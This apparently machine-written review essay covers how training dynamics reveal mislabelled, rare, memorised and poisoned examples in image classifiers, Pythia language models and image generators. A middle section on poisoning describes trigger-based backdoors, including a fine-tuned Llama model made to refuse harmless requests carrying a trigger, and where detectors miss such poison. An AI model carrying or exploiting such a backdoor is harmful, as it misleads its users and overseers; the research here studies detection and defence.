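Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits. Maini and colleagues' figures show forgetting time beating the existing signals only on Imagenette, although they claim it does so on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, for instance, total confidence did slightly better without a second stage of training. The combined score was best or tied for best on every dataset.

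Counting forgetting events was worse than chance at finding mislabelled examples on three datasets, although Toneva and colleagues had found that the network forgot mislabelled images most often. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model often learns a wrong label so late that it has little time to forget it. Toneva and colleagues also treated images that the network never learned as forgotten infinitely many times, which would have moved many mislabelled images to the top of their ranking.

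The main argument for second-split forgetting is that it doesn't flag examples just for being hard or rare. In a mixture of MNIST digits and the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, the classifier learned many correctly labelled photographs as late as mislabelled ones, but forgot only the mislabelled ones quickly. To test the effect of rarity, the researchers grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger classes, each with subgroups of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Learning time correlated strongly with the size of an image's subgroup, while forgetting time hardly did.

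However, even the smallest of these subgroups had about 16 images in each half, so the second stage kept training the model on images from the same subgroups. These images were much less isolated than Feldman's singletons. The main experiments on real images planted rare and mislabelled examples separately. Only an experiment with artificial data combined very rare examples with mislabelled ones, and the model forgot the mislabelled examples quickly and the rare ones slowly.

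Maini and colleagues deleted training images and retrained. On the unaltered CIFAR-10, deleting the latest-learned images lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones, while deleting the earliest-forgotten images lowered it less. When the data contained planted errors, deleting the earliest-forgotten images raised accuracy. These results are some indirect evidence that late-learned images include many useful rare ones, while early-forgotten images are mostly errors or poor examples of their class.

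One experiment shows how the method can mistake valid examples for errors. The researchers trained a classifier to separate horses from aeroplanes, and the first images it forgot included aeroplanes against green backgrounds and horses against blue ones. These images were correctly labelled, but the classifier had apparently learned to associate green with horses and blue with aeroplanes, so the examples in the second half contradicted them. A rare example is therefore safe from this mistake only if it has little in common with the other examples. If it shares a misleading feature with a different class, the model may forget it as quickly as a mislabelled example.

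Forgetting times were fairly stable across random seeds, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.52 for learning times. Forgetting times depend on the learning rate in the second stage. The model learns the second half without forgetting anything if the rate is very low, and may forget everything if the rate is very high.

Maini and colleagues also applied the method to images from two generative models, a diffusion model and an older type called a GAN. They used 50,000 generated images, labelled by a separate classifier, as the first half and real CIFAR-10 photographs as the second. Deleting the most easily forgotten generated images improved a new classifier's accuracy on real photographs by up to 10% for the GAN and by less than 2% for the diffusion model, whose images were probably closer to real ones. A developer could screen a batch of outputs this way, but would have to train another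 model on them. The test also measures how useful an image is for training a classifier, not whether the generator behaved unusually.

### Tests on models that generate text

Second-split forgetting also worked on a small text task. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They list ten sentences that the model forgot by the third epoch of the second stage, and all ten had the wrong label. BERT is an encoder. It reads the whole sentence at once and, after fine-tuning, assigns it a label. Most current chatbots are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it.

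*Identifying Noise in Human-Created Datasets using Training Dynamics from Generative Models* (Hanafi, Jindal and colleagues, 2025) found that methods for detecting noise with encoders do not carry over directly to autoregressive models, because the two learn differently. The paper's method, TDRanker, ranks examples from easy to hard to learn and treats the hardest as likely noise. Hanafi, Jindal and colleagues tested it on BERT and two autoregressive models, GPT-2 and the 256-million-parameter LaMini-Cerebras, and report that it cleaned datasets at least twice as fast as earlier methods. But a single ranking by difficulty cannot separate rare, correct answers from wrong ones.

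In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted rare examples that a language model could learn only by memorising them. In most of the 2,000 training examples, the model had to extract details such as a phone number from an invented job application. In the other 1 to 10%, it had to give the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters.

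To measure memorisation, they split the data in half and trained one model on each half. The first model's advantage on a token x_t from its own half is

$$\text{TRA}_t=\log p_{\theta}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where p_θ is that model's probability for the token, p_ref is the other model's, and x_{<t} is the text before the token. If both models have learned how to write a phone number, they might give the opening bracket probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, an advantage of only 0.02. If only one has seen a particular applicant's favourite number, the probabilities of its first token might be 0.6 and 0.001, an advantage of 6.4. This needs two models, instead of the hundreds used for the memorisation score.

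The rarer the planted questions were, the more strongly the models memorised their answers. At 1%, which is 20 examples, memorisation was far stronger than in a model trained on the same questions alone. At 5 to 10%, there was little difference. This was partly because the researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out validation data. A model trained only on random numbers had nothing to generalise, so its best checkpoint came after one epoch. In the mixture, the ordinary questions kept improving the validation loss for several more epochs, and each epoch gave the model another chance to memorise the random numbers.

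Rarity alone was not enough to cause memorisation. In a variant, 1% of the questions asked for a number that followed from details in the application by a hidden rule. Memorisation stayed near the level expected by chance when the rule was simple enough to learn, and rose only when the rule was too hard to learn. A rare example therefore shows strong memorisation if the rest of the data does not help to predict it.

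This advantage measures what a model has stored, whether or not it is correct, so a wrong phone number would score as high as a right one. For text that neither model trained on, the expected advantage is zero because the two halves are random. A high score can therefore help to find memorised training data, but a new output can be bizarre without raising the score.

### An exact baseline for memorisation

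A second model gives only an approximate measure of how predictable a text is from general patterns, but researchers can calculate this exactly for an artificial language. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, made a language of 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Each sentence has one token from each of categories A to E, in that order, and one from category U at either the start or the end.

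An untrained model that gives all 60 tokens equal probability needs 6 × log₂60 = 35.44 bits to encode a sentence, where the number of bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the sentence's probability. A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences it has seen, must choose between two positions for U and ten tokens in each of six places. It needs

$$\log_2(2\times10^6)=20.93\ \text{bits}$$

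Perfect generalisation therefore saves 14.51 bits. If the model encodes its training sentences in fewer than 20.93 bits on average, it must have memorised something about them.

The model can gain only a little this way. The training set contained 50,000 of the 100,000 possible combinations of A to E, so memorising exactly which half it was trained on would lower its loss on training sentences by one more bit on average. Its loss on valid sentences from the other half can keep rising without limit.

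Wang and colleagues trained three tiny transformers (roughly 2,000 to 200,000 parameters, judging by their dimensions) for a million steps, or 128 passes over the data. At first, the code lengths of seen and unseen sentences fell together towards the baseline in all three models. In the smallest model, they stayed close to it. In the larger two, code lengths later dropped below the baseline for seen sentences and rose for unseen ones, most of all in the largest model.

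They also measured how often a model gave a seen sentence a higher probability than an unseen one, which is the AUROC for using the loss to identify training sentences. The AUROC started near 0.5 in every model and ended modestly above 0.5 in the smallest model, at about 0.88 in the middle one and close to 1 in the largest.

Wang and colleagues' results matter for detecting anomalies, although they planted none. Every unseen sentence was grammatical and came from the same language as the training data, yet a detector that flagged high losses in the largest model would have flagged more and more of them as training went on. Large language models make far fewer passes over most of their data, so the effect should be weaker in them, though fine-tuning on a small dataset could produce it. Nobody knows the exact probabilities of natural text, so researchers cannot calculate the same baseline for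 a real chatbot.

### Poison that models learn quickly

Most of the planted anomalies so far have been harder to learn than ordinary examples, but poisoned examples are often easier. An attacker alters them so that the model links a hidden signal, called a trigger, to a response the attacker has chosen. The model then behaves normally until the trigger appears. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports tests of nine types of poisoning on image classifiers. For all nine, average loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones during the first few epochs. Loss on the poisoned examples fell even faster when the attack was stronger or a larger share of the data was poisoned.

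*BackdoorBench* (2024), a larger comparison, confirms the pattern in most cases. It suggests that the pattern arises because poisoned examples all push the model towards the same answer, while clean examples push it towards many. Kwag and colleagues found a similar advantage for atypical images that shared a direction.

In some of the *BackdoorBench* tests, however, the model learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the clean ones and still ended up with a working backdoor. Even when the average loss on poisoned examples falls quickly, some of them can keep a high loss. A developer who inspects only the fastest-learned examples could therefore miss part of an attack, and would also have to look through many duplicates and typical examples that the model learns just as quickly.

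Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) write in *Pots* that researchers had tested this way of isolating poison only on traditional models, not on large language models. The method in *Pots* checks each training step and does not use per-example losses. The trainer declares which data a step used, and an auditor repeats the step from the same starting parameters but updates only the last layer or last few layers. The auditor rejects the step if the trainer's new parameters in those layers differ too much from the auditor's.

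They tested this while fine-tuning four language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For three of them, checking only the last layer revealed a clear difference once about 10% of the examples in a batch were poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B, the difference appeared only at 50%, although checking more layers made lower rates detectable. The higher threshold matters because Llama-3.2-1B was also the easiest to attack at low rates. With 10% of a batch poisoned, it wrongly refused 56% of harmless requests that contained the trigger, compared with 16 to 43% for the other three.

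The check was up to three times faster than the training step itself, though it needs the same hardware as the trainer. Seddik and colleagues report how far the parameters of a poisoned step deviate relative to those of an honest one, but not how often the check would wrongly reject an honest step. The check detects only a mismatch between the declared data and the data used. If a developer unknowingly collects poisoned web pages and declares them, the auditor will train on the same pages, get the same parameters and accept the step.

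### What a developer has to know in advance

Tests with planted examples give good evidence that a model's training record can separate wrong labels from examples that are merely hard, provided that other correctly labelled examples contradict the wrong ones. The evidence that it can separate wrong labels from very rare examples is weaker, because it comes mainly from artificial data and a linear model. No method in these tests separates wrong labels from valid examples that conflict with a shortcut the model has learned. Siddiqui and colleagues could not reliably separate wrong labels from out-of-distribution images either.

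A search for poisoned examples would often start with those the model learned first, rather than those it learned last, where a search for wrong labels would start. A developer who does not know which problem the data has must check both groups, and may still miss poison that the model learned at an ordinary speed.

Even with more probes, researchers still need to know what to look for. The method in *Metadata Archaeology* assigns every example to one of the planted groups, even if it belongs to none of them. A quickly learned poisoned image would probably have a loss curve close to those of typical images, so the method would label it "typical", perhaps with high confidence. A probe made of poisoned images could correct this for one type of attack, but *BackdoorBench* found that models learn some types faster than others. Siddiqui and colleagues had their clearest success with minority groups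 when they had a validation set with known members of each group, which a developer facing a new kind of anomaly would not have.

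## Saved checkpoints of language models

When a language model trains on each text only once, the training log doesn't show how the loss on that text changes over time. Researchers can reconstruct this trajectory by measuring the loss at saved checkpoints. Most who do this use the Pythia models, because EleutherAI published their checkpoints, training data and data order.

### Predicting which text a model will reproduce

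*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to use checkpoints to forecast what a finished model will memorise. The paper considered an engineer who wants to know, before paying for a full training run, whether the model will memorise a small set of sensitive texts. A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, reproduced the following 32 exactly. The forecast was that the finished model would reproduce whatever the checkpoint could already reproduce.

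They tested it on the first 23 million training sequences, which every checkpoint they used had already processed. These are the results for the 12-billion-parameter model:

| Sequences processed | Share of the run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 44 million | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 65 million | 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 85 million | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
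| 105 million | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

Precision was high from the start, meaning that if the earliest checkpoint could reproduce a sequence, the finished model usually could too. But that checkpoint identified only half of the sequences that the finished model memorised, and an engineer who wants to be sure that a text is safe needs high recall. An earlier draft had reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code.

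The same figures show that memorisation changes after exposure. By the end of training, the model could no longer reproduce about 8% of the sequences it could reproduce at the first checkpoint. Half of the sequences it had memorised by the end were ones it had trained on before the first checkpoint but could not yet reproduce at that point. It must have memorised these later because of other copies in the later data or its own general improvement.

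Small, fully trained models predicted memorisation better than early checkpoints of the large model did for the same computation. Training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters takes about 58% of the computation needed for the 12-billion one. The smaller model predicted the larger one's memorisation with a recall of 0.795, against 0.711 for the larger model's own checkpoint after the same amount of computation. A 2.8-billion model reached 0.658 with 23% of the computation. The comparison is approximate because the checkpoint test covered only the first 23 million sequences. Neither method came close to the recall an engineer would need without using much of the computation of the full run.

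### Copies, templates and rare sequences

A test of exact reproduction does not distinguish a software licence from an obscure poem. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides the sequences that Pythia models memorise into three kinds. Recitation is reproducing text that appears at least six times in the training data. Reconstruction is continuing an obvious pattern, such as a numbered list or a repeated phrase, which a model can do even if it never saw the sequence. Recollection covers the remaining sequences, which appear at most five times and follow no simple pattern.

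Prashanth and colleagues based the cutoff of six copies on the loss. They compared memorised and unmemorised sequences by perplexity, the exponential of the per-example loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the two groups differed most at six copies and hardly at all when the text had very many copies. Low loss is therefore good evidence that a model has memorised a rarely copied sequence, but poor evidence for a heavily copied one. Separate statistical models for the three kinds of sequence predicted memorisation better than one model for all sequences did.

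Recitation accounted for most memorised text at every model size. Larger models memorised more sequences that have few copies, a category called recollection. Its share of memorised text rose from 4.5% in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3% in the 12-billion-parameter model. In the largest model, recollection also grew faster than the other kinds of memorisation for most of the training run.

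However, a sequence with few exact copies can still have common content. Prashanth and colleagues found that recollected text was often legal or religious. They suspect that the model had learned many slightly different versions of the same text, such as several translations of one verse. They also found that rare tokens made recollection less likely.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked more closely at sequences that a model seemed to have memorised after very few exposures. In their sample for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, 94% of the memorised sequences occurred at least once in every five million training examples, or roughly 30 times in a full run. They examined the other 6% manually. Just over half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and about a fifth were variants of more common text.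 The rest were number series, repetitions or combinations of frequent patterns. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the model had trained on the sequence could already produce it word for word.

The researchers also directly tested memorisation from a single exposure. They took Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at step 80,000, put one new text into the next batch and trained for 200 steps. With batches of 128 sequences, the larger model could reproduce 12 tokens of the text on average at its best, and only about 5 if the researchers had shuffled its tokens. Larger batches reduced the effect, and the original Pythia runs used batches of 1,024. Models of this size are therefore very unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage after a single exposure.

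### Splitting a change in loss into three factors

If copies were all that mattered, no sequence with only a few would be memorised. Eichin and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what distinguishes the ones that are, by splitting each change in a sequence's loss into parts. At one training step s, the part that comes from a source ρ is

$$\mathcal{I}_s^{\rho}(x)=-\lVert\Phi_s(x)\rVert\;\lVert u_s^{\rho}\rVert\;\cos\left(\Phi_s(x),u_s^{\rho}\right)$$

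Here x is the sequence whose loss we are following. The source ρ can be a training sequence in the batch, the momentum from earlier batches, or weight decay, and u is the part of the parameter update that comes from ρ. Φ is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. With this average, the sources' contributions add up exactly to the total change in loss, while a single gradient gives only an approximation.

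The three factors have plain meanings:

- **Sensitivity**, ‖Φ‖, is how strongly the loss on x reacts to any movement of the parameters.
- **Update size**, ‖u‖, is how far this source moves them.
- **Alignment**, the cosine, is how well the direction of that movement suits x. It runs from −1 to 1.

With a sensitivity of 2, an update size of 0.01 and an alignment of 0.35, the loss falls by 0.007. If the alignment is 0.18, the loss falls by about half as much. If the alignment is −0.05, the loss rises by 0.001.

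Eichin and colleagues applied this to the four groups of 32 sequences: recited sequences, recollected sequences and a control group for each. The groups' losses had separated by step 1,000. They had removed code and repetitive patterns from the data, so reconstruction played little part.

They could not replay the real training steps because the Pythia releases lack the optimiser's data. Instead, they simulated one update at each checkpoint, using a batch from the end of the training data with the studied sequence added. This shows how training on the sequence would have changed the model at that point, whether or not the sequence had already appeared in training.

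In the 1-billion-parameter model, sensitivity and update size followed similar trends in all four groups, but alignment differed. Through most of later training, the alignment between a sequence and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls. One more exposure to a recited sequence therefore lowers its loss more efficiently.

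Updates from other training data, by contrast, tended to raise the loss on recited sequences from step 256, and the effect grew until the end of training. For recollected sequences and controls, the alignment with other data stayed near zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited text needs many copies because the rest of training keeps erasing it and each copy restores it. A recollected sequence needs only a few copies because its gradient is almost at right angles to those of other data, like the gradient of an isolated rare example in the theory of gradient directions.

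To test this account, the researchers used influence scores from the first 2,000 training steps to choose 0.02% of the 1-billion-parameter model's parameters outside the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers). After they set these to zero in the finished model, it could reproduce almost none of the 64 memorised sequences. With scores from later in training, zeroing 0.002% was enough, and the loss on the controls barely changed. This is good evidence that the scores identify parameters involved in memorisation. However, the method does not help find unknown memorised text, because the researchers needed the 64 sequences to choose the parameters.

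The simulation omits the momentum term. At Pythia's settings, the current batch's gradient makes up only a tenth of the running average that moves the parameters, and gradients from earlier batches make up the rest. Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that the omission could bias their results.

### Predicting memorisation at step 10,000

They then tested whether these quantities could predict memorisation. A linear classifier used each sequence's features at one checkpoint to predict whether the finished model would reproduce it. The features were the loss, sensitivity, update size, and three alignments (with the sequence's own update, other data and weight decay). The table shows accuracy at step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training.

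| Model | Loss alone | Loss and the five other features |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 77.3% | 88.3% |

The five features other than loss reached 75.0% for the smaller model. Up to step 256, every combination of features scored 67 to 69%. Loss alone works less well in the larger model because a larger model also predicts ordinary text well, so memorised sequences stand out less. In that model, loss alone matched the combined features only at the final checkpoint.

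With only 128 sequences, the gains are 8 more correct predictions for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one. The smaller model's two figures each have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The gain at 6.9 billion parameters is more convincing.

Half of the sequences in the sample were memorised, a far higher share than an engineer would face. If 1% of a real dataset were memorised and the classifier were right 90.6% of the time on both memorised and unmemorised sequences, its precision would be about 9%.

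The labels are also not fully reliable. Eichin and colleagues took their memorised sequences from a published list, but the models failed to reproduce 10 to 20% of them. They attribute this to small numerical differences between computers, since one different token is enough to break a 32-token match. In a set of 64 sequences, 10 to 20% is 6 to 13 sequences, about the same as the gain from the extra features.

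Another weakness is that the controls came from the end of the training data, while the memorised sequences could come from anywhere. By a later checkpoint, the model had therefore trained on some of the memorised sequences but none of the controls. This should matter little at step 10,000, at least for sequences with few copies. It matters more at step 40,000, where the smaller model's accuracy peaked at 96.1%. By then the model could already reproduce many of the sequences, so the classifier was partly detecting existing memorisation rather than predicting it. The paper is also inconsistent about whether sequences in one control group had more than five copies or at most five. This is probably a slip, but it leaves some doubt about how well the controls match the memorised sequences.

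These results can't be compared directly with the 2023 recall of 0.5, which was measured on millions of sequences in their natural proportions. Computing the new features for a whole training set is not feasible, and Eichin and colleagues call their test a proof of concept. The more useful result may be how informative the plain loss is. By step 10,000, the 1-billion-parameter model's top prediction was correct for over 80% of the tokens in memorised sequences, almost double the share for the controls. The 2023 study's all-or-nothing test would have missed most of that progress.

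### Why the loss on rare text can be low

In image classifiers, a rare example usually keeps a high loss for a long time, but the loss on rare sequences that Pythia goes on to memorise soon drops below that of their controls. A developer who looked for these sequences in the text with the highest cumulative loss, as one would with a classifier, would miss them because they are towards the low end of the ranking.

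The main reason is that "memorised" means something different for images and for text. An image has a high memorisation score when the rest of the data predicts its label badly, whereas a language model most easily learns to recite text that it can already half predict. Huang and colleagues tested this by inserting new web texts into Pythia's training data, along with copies whose tokens were shuffled. The models memorised less of the shuffled text, which is about as unusual as text can be, than of the original in all but one of the comparisons between checkpoints, even though the loss on the shuffled texts they did memorise fell faster.

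For a classifier, "rare" usually means that few images look similar, but in the Pythia studies it means that few exact copies exist. An unusual translation of a famous prayer therefore counts as rare even though the training data contains dozens of similar ones. A recipe in Faroese also has few copies, but its loss would probably stay high, and the model would probably never be able to reproduce it. This does not contradict Feldman's theory, because the theory concerns cases that the rest of the data does not predict.

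A low early loss doesn't identify rare text either, because heavily duplicated text reaches a low loss even earlier. The trajectories separate text the model will recite from text it won't. Among high-loss sequences, they don't distinguish the Faroese recipe from garbled web pages, and the work on recitation and recollection offers no way to do so.

### Forgetting after exposure

Pythia's later checkpoints are too far apart to show what happens just after the model trains on a sequence. Huang and colleagues measured recall every 10 steps in their single-exposure test. The length of text that the model could recite peaked 25 to 100 steps after exposure and then declined. They think momentum causes the delay, since it keeps moving the parameters in the direction of a batch's gradient for some time after training on that batch. If so, Eichin and colleagues left out a term, momentum, that matters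 during the steps when the model memorises a sequence.

The stage of training also affects memorisation. Huang and colleagues inserted the same texts at regular intervals into runs resumed from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000, and the later checkpoints memorised longer passages. A text's trajectory therefore depends partly on its position in the training data. Larger models also memorised more, with the 2.8-billion-parameter model memorising more after 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40.

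The researchers who made the 2023 forecasts had assumed, based on an earlier finding, that a text's position in training did not affect memorisation. They therefore suggested that engineers move sensitive texts to the start of training, where an early checkpoint could show whether the model was memorising them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that later studies with better methods, including *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, found more memorisation of later data. They also cite evidence that models gradually forget early data unless it is repeated. Moving a sensitive text to the start may therefore reduce memorisation, but the test would no longer show whether the model would have memorised the text in its original place.

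Biderman and colleagues also mention a finding that models absorb new text most readily 10 to 20% of the way through training. This seems to conflict with the steady increase that Huang and colleagues saw. Both could be right, because Huang and colleagues tested no starting point between 7% and 56% of the run.

A model's loss on text it trained on can keep falling even as the model forgets that text. Researchers can detect this by repeating the comparison from *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* at later checkpoints. In its simplest form, the comparison is the difference in mean loss between text the model trained on and text it never trained on, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have had the same mean loss. Suppose that just after training, the mean loss is 2.70 on the first group and 2.78 on the second, and that 10,000 steps later it is 2.61 and 2.63. The loss on the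 first group has fallen by 0.09, which would look like steady learning without a comparison group, but the effect of having trained on that text has shrunk from 0.08 to 0.02.

### Learning curves of single tokens

Averaging loss over a sequence hides most of what happens to individual tokens. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five language models with 124 million parameters each, using a different random seed and data order for each model. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and, at every checkpoint, recorded the loss in bits on each of one million held-out tokens.

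They fitted a smooth curve to each token's losses and took several measurements from it. The age of acquisition is the training step at which the curve has fallen halfway from chance level to its minimum. Forgettability is the sum of all the rises along the curve. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance level is 15.6 bits. If a token's curve falls from there to 4 bits, rises to 7 and then falls to 3, its forgettability is 3 bits and its age of acquisition is the step at which the curve first reaches 9.3 bits.

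The curves were very similar across runs. The median token's curve in one run was closer to its curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. Correlations between runs were 0.84 for age of acquisition and 0.79 for forgettability. Sudden rises and falls often appeared at similar points in all five runs, so neither the random seed nor the contents of a particular batch can explain them. Chang and colleagues infer that a model has to learn some things before it can learn others.

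Token frequency accounted for 76% of the variation in age of acquisition, with common tokens learned first. This is the closest parallel in language models to classifiers learning rare examples late. Frequency, local word patterns, context length and three other features together accounted for only 27% of the variation in forgettability.

A rise, or "forgetting", means that the model now gives the actual next word a lower probability. It cannot mean losing a memorised passage, since the models never saw these passages. The change is sometimes an improvement. For example, the token "lane" after "fast" has high forgettability in a text about a software tool called fastlane. A model that has learned more about English may well give that continuation a lower probability, which would be right in most texts. Chang and colleagues point out that the new predictions may match real text better overall.

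An early age of acquisition can mislead too. The researchers selected 122 tokens that were among both the earliest 1% to be acquired and the 1% least expected from the four preceding tokens. For 96% of them, the loss never improved on chance by more than 5%. Their loss curves reached a minimum almost immediately and then rose, so the halfway point of the fall did not indicate learning. A detector that used only the timing of the fall would group tokens the model never learned with those it learned most easily.

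These were small models that made about six passes over their data. Chang and colleagues note that larger models learn some examples that smaller ones get stuck on, so the curves may have different shapes for larger models.

### Accuracy before memorisation

In some tasks a checkpoint can show whether a model solved a problem before it memorised the solution. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two sets of mathematics problems with worked solutions, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Each problem has one correct answer but many possible solutions, so a model that reaches the answer with wording different from the training solution is not simply copying.

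For each training problem, they sampled several solutions from the model after each epoch and recorded the share with the correct answer. They also computed the perplexity of the solution in the training data, and counted it as memorised once the perplexity was no longer above a threshold p. Pre-memorisation accuracy at epoch m is then

$$\min\left\{\max_{m'\le m}\text{Acc}_{m'}\cdot\mathbb{1}\left[\text{Perp}_{m'}>p\right],\;\text{Acc}_m\right\}$$

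This is the best accuracy that the model has reached on the problem without having memorised its solution, capped at its present accuracy. Two invented problems show the difference, with a threshold of 1.5:

| Problem | Accuracy, epochs 1–4 | Perplexity, epochs 1–4 | Pre-memorisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved first | 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 | 2.4, 1.8, 1.3, 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Copied | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 2.6, 1.9, 1.2, 1.1 | 0.1 |

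At the last epoch the two problems look identical.

Averaged over the training set, this measure predicted accuracy on new problems well. Across runs with different learning rates, numbers of epochs and amounts of data, it explained 94% of the variation in test accuracy for Llama on GSM8K and 95% on MATH. For Gemma, it explained 97% on GSM8K and 88% on MATH. Final training accuracy predicted test accuracy poorly, since several models solved almost every training problem but still differed widely on the test.

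Part of this success comes from the choice of the threshold p. Kang and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one that best predicted test accuracy. A threshold chosen on one to three runs also worked on other runs, and one chosen on half of the test problems worked on the other half, so the threshold did not simply fit noise. But a developer needs test data to set the threshold, and could use that data to measure test accuracy directly.

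Pre-memorisation accuracy is more useful for individual problems. Kang and colleagues made the models begin their answers with "First" or "We know that", which differed from the opening of the memorised solution. The models were almost perfect with the original prompts, but the new openings lowered their accuracy, and did so far more on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy. The measure therefore showed which correct answers were fragile, which final accuracy did not. Kang and colleagues also had a language model rephrase the problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy and added the results to the training set. This approach needed only half to two-thirds as much data to match the accuracy achieved with randomly chosen additions.

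Pre-memorisation accuracy would have trouble distinguishing bad data from valid problems that are too hard for the model, because it would be near zero for both. If the answer key says 54 where the correct answer is 45, a model that solves the problem properly gets no credit until it memorises the wrong solution. Kang and colleagues did not test this. The method also needs an answer that a program can check separately from the wording, which most text does not have.

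### The case for studying training dynamics

Biderman and colleagues argue for this kind of research on the grounds that developers mostly study finished models and patch whatever is wrong with them. Their example is the image generator DALL-E 2, which produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words like "female" to users' prompts, which changed the pictures but left the bias in the model. Biderman and colleagues would rather have a theory of why training produces a behaviour. They propose to measure progress towards it by the ability to predict a property before a run ends, to intervene while the run is under way, and to design training so that the property appears reliably.

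Prediction has advanced mainly for averages. Developers can forecast a model's final loss from its size and training budget, and pre-memorisation accuracy tracks the average test score. An anomaly detector would need forecasts for single sequences, which are much weaker. Biderman and colleagues describe memorisation research as one of the more scientific areas of the field, but they list predicting which specific sequences a model will memorise as an open problem.

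They write that the 2023 study found that intermediate checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller, fully trained models. The study's corrected figures do not support this when both use the same amount of compute, because the checkpoint then had only slightly higher precision than the smaller model and clearly lower recall.

There is less to report on intervention. Eichin and colleagues removed memorisation from models after training, and they say their work does not establish how to prevent it during training. Kang and colleagues came closer by using the record of one training run to choose better data for the next.

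Biderman and colleagues also reject the objection that training is too complex and random for a theory, arguing that other sciences have found statistical laws for random processes. The token curves that recurred in five separate runs support them, at least for small models. They also disagree that engineering works well enough without theory, because what works at one scale often gives little guidance at the next. They are right about scale, but the same problem affects training signals. Loss alone predicted memorisation less accurately at 6.9 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and nobody has published the same test on a model of the size that companies now deploy.

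Some safety researchers argue that deployed models need fixes now, before a theory is available. Biderman and colleagues agree and present their programme as an addition to such fixes. Developers who already save checkpoints to recover from crashes would have little extra to do, mainly keeping the checkpoints and a record of the data order. Outside researchers can do this work only on the few model families whose developers release both.

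## Training runs of image generators

Tests for verbatim text and label-based scores don't carry over directly to image generators, because these models rarely reproduce a picture pixel for pixel and their training images may have no labels. Researchers can instead count how often each kind of picture appears among thousands of generated images. Such counts show that a generator may copy rare training images, average out their unusual features or, after retraining on generated pictures, largely stop producing them.

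### Memorisation scores without labels

Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, adapted Feldman's memorisation score by replacing the probability of the correct label with the likelihood of the whole image:

$$M_i=\log P_A(x_i\mid D)-\log P_A(x_i\mid D^{\setminus i})$$

D is the training set, D^{∖i} is the same set without image x_i, and P_A is the likelihood averaged over models that procedure A produces with different random seeds. A score of 10 means the image is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely when the training set includes it.

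To avoid retraining for every image, they split the data at random into K = 10 parts, trained ten models that each left out one part, and repeated this L = 10 times. Of the resulting 100 models, 90 trained on any given image and 10 did not. The estimate is

$$\hat M_i=\log\left[\frac{1}{L(K-1)}\sum_{m\,\in\,\text{in}}p_m(x_i)\right]-\log\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{m\,\in\,\text{out}}p_m(x_i)\right]$$

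where p_m(x_i) is the likelihood under model m, and "in" and "out" are the models that trained with and without the image. Because the formula averages likelihoods before taking the logarithm, the highest likelihood in each group dominates. If nine of the ten "out" models give a log-likelihood of −180 and one gives −120, the second term is about −122. The highest of 90 values also tends to exceed the highest of 10, so the estimate may be too high for images whose likelihood varies a lot between runs.

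The experiments used variational autoencoders (VAEs), generative models in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder turns a code into a probability distribution over images. On CIFAR-10, scores ran from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97. Such large scores are normal for images because each image has many pixel values. With 3,072 values per image, the median is only about 0.03 per value. Van den Burg and Williams give no general threshold for a high score and warn against comparing scores between datasets.

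During training on MNIST, the scores of the most memorised images rose early and then levelled off. At the higher of two learning rates, these scores were already large before a gap appeared between training and test loss. At the lower rate no gap appeared, yet one image still scored about 80. Its log-likelihood was about −178 under models that had not trained on it and about −97, roughly average for its digit, under models that had. Stopping training when the test loss starts to rise would therefore not have prevented this memorisation.

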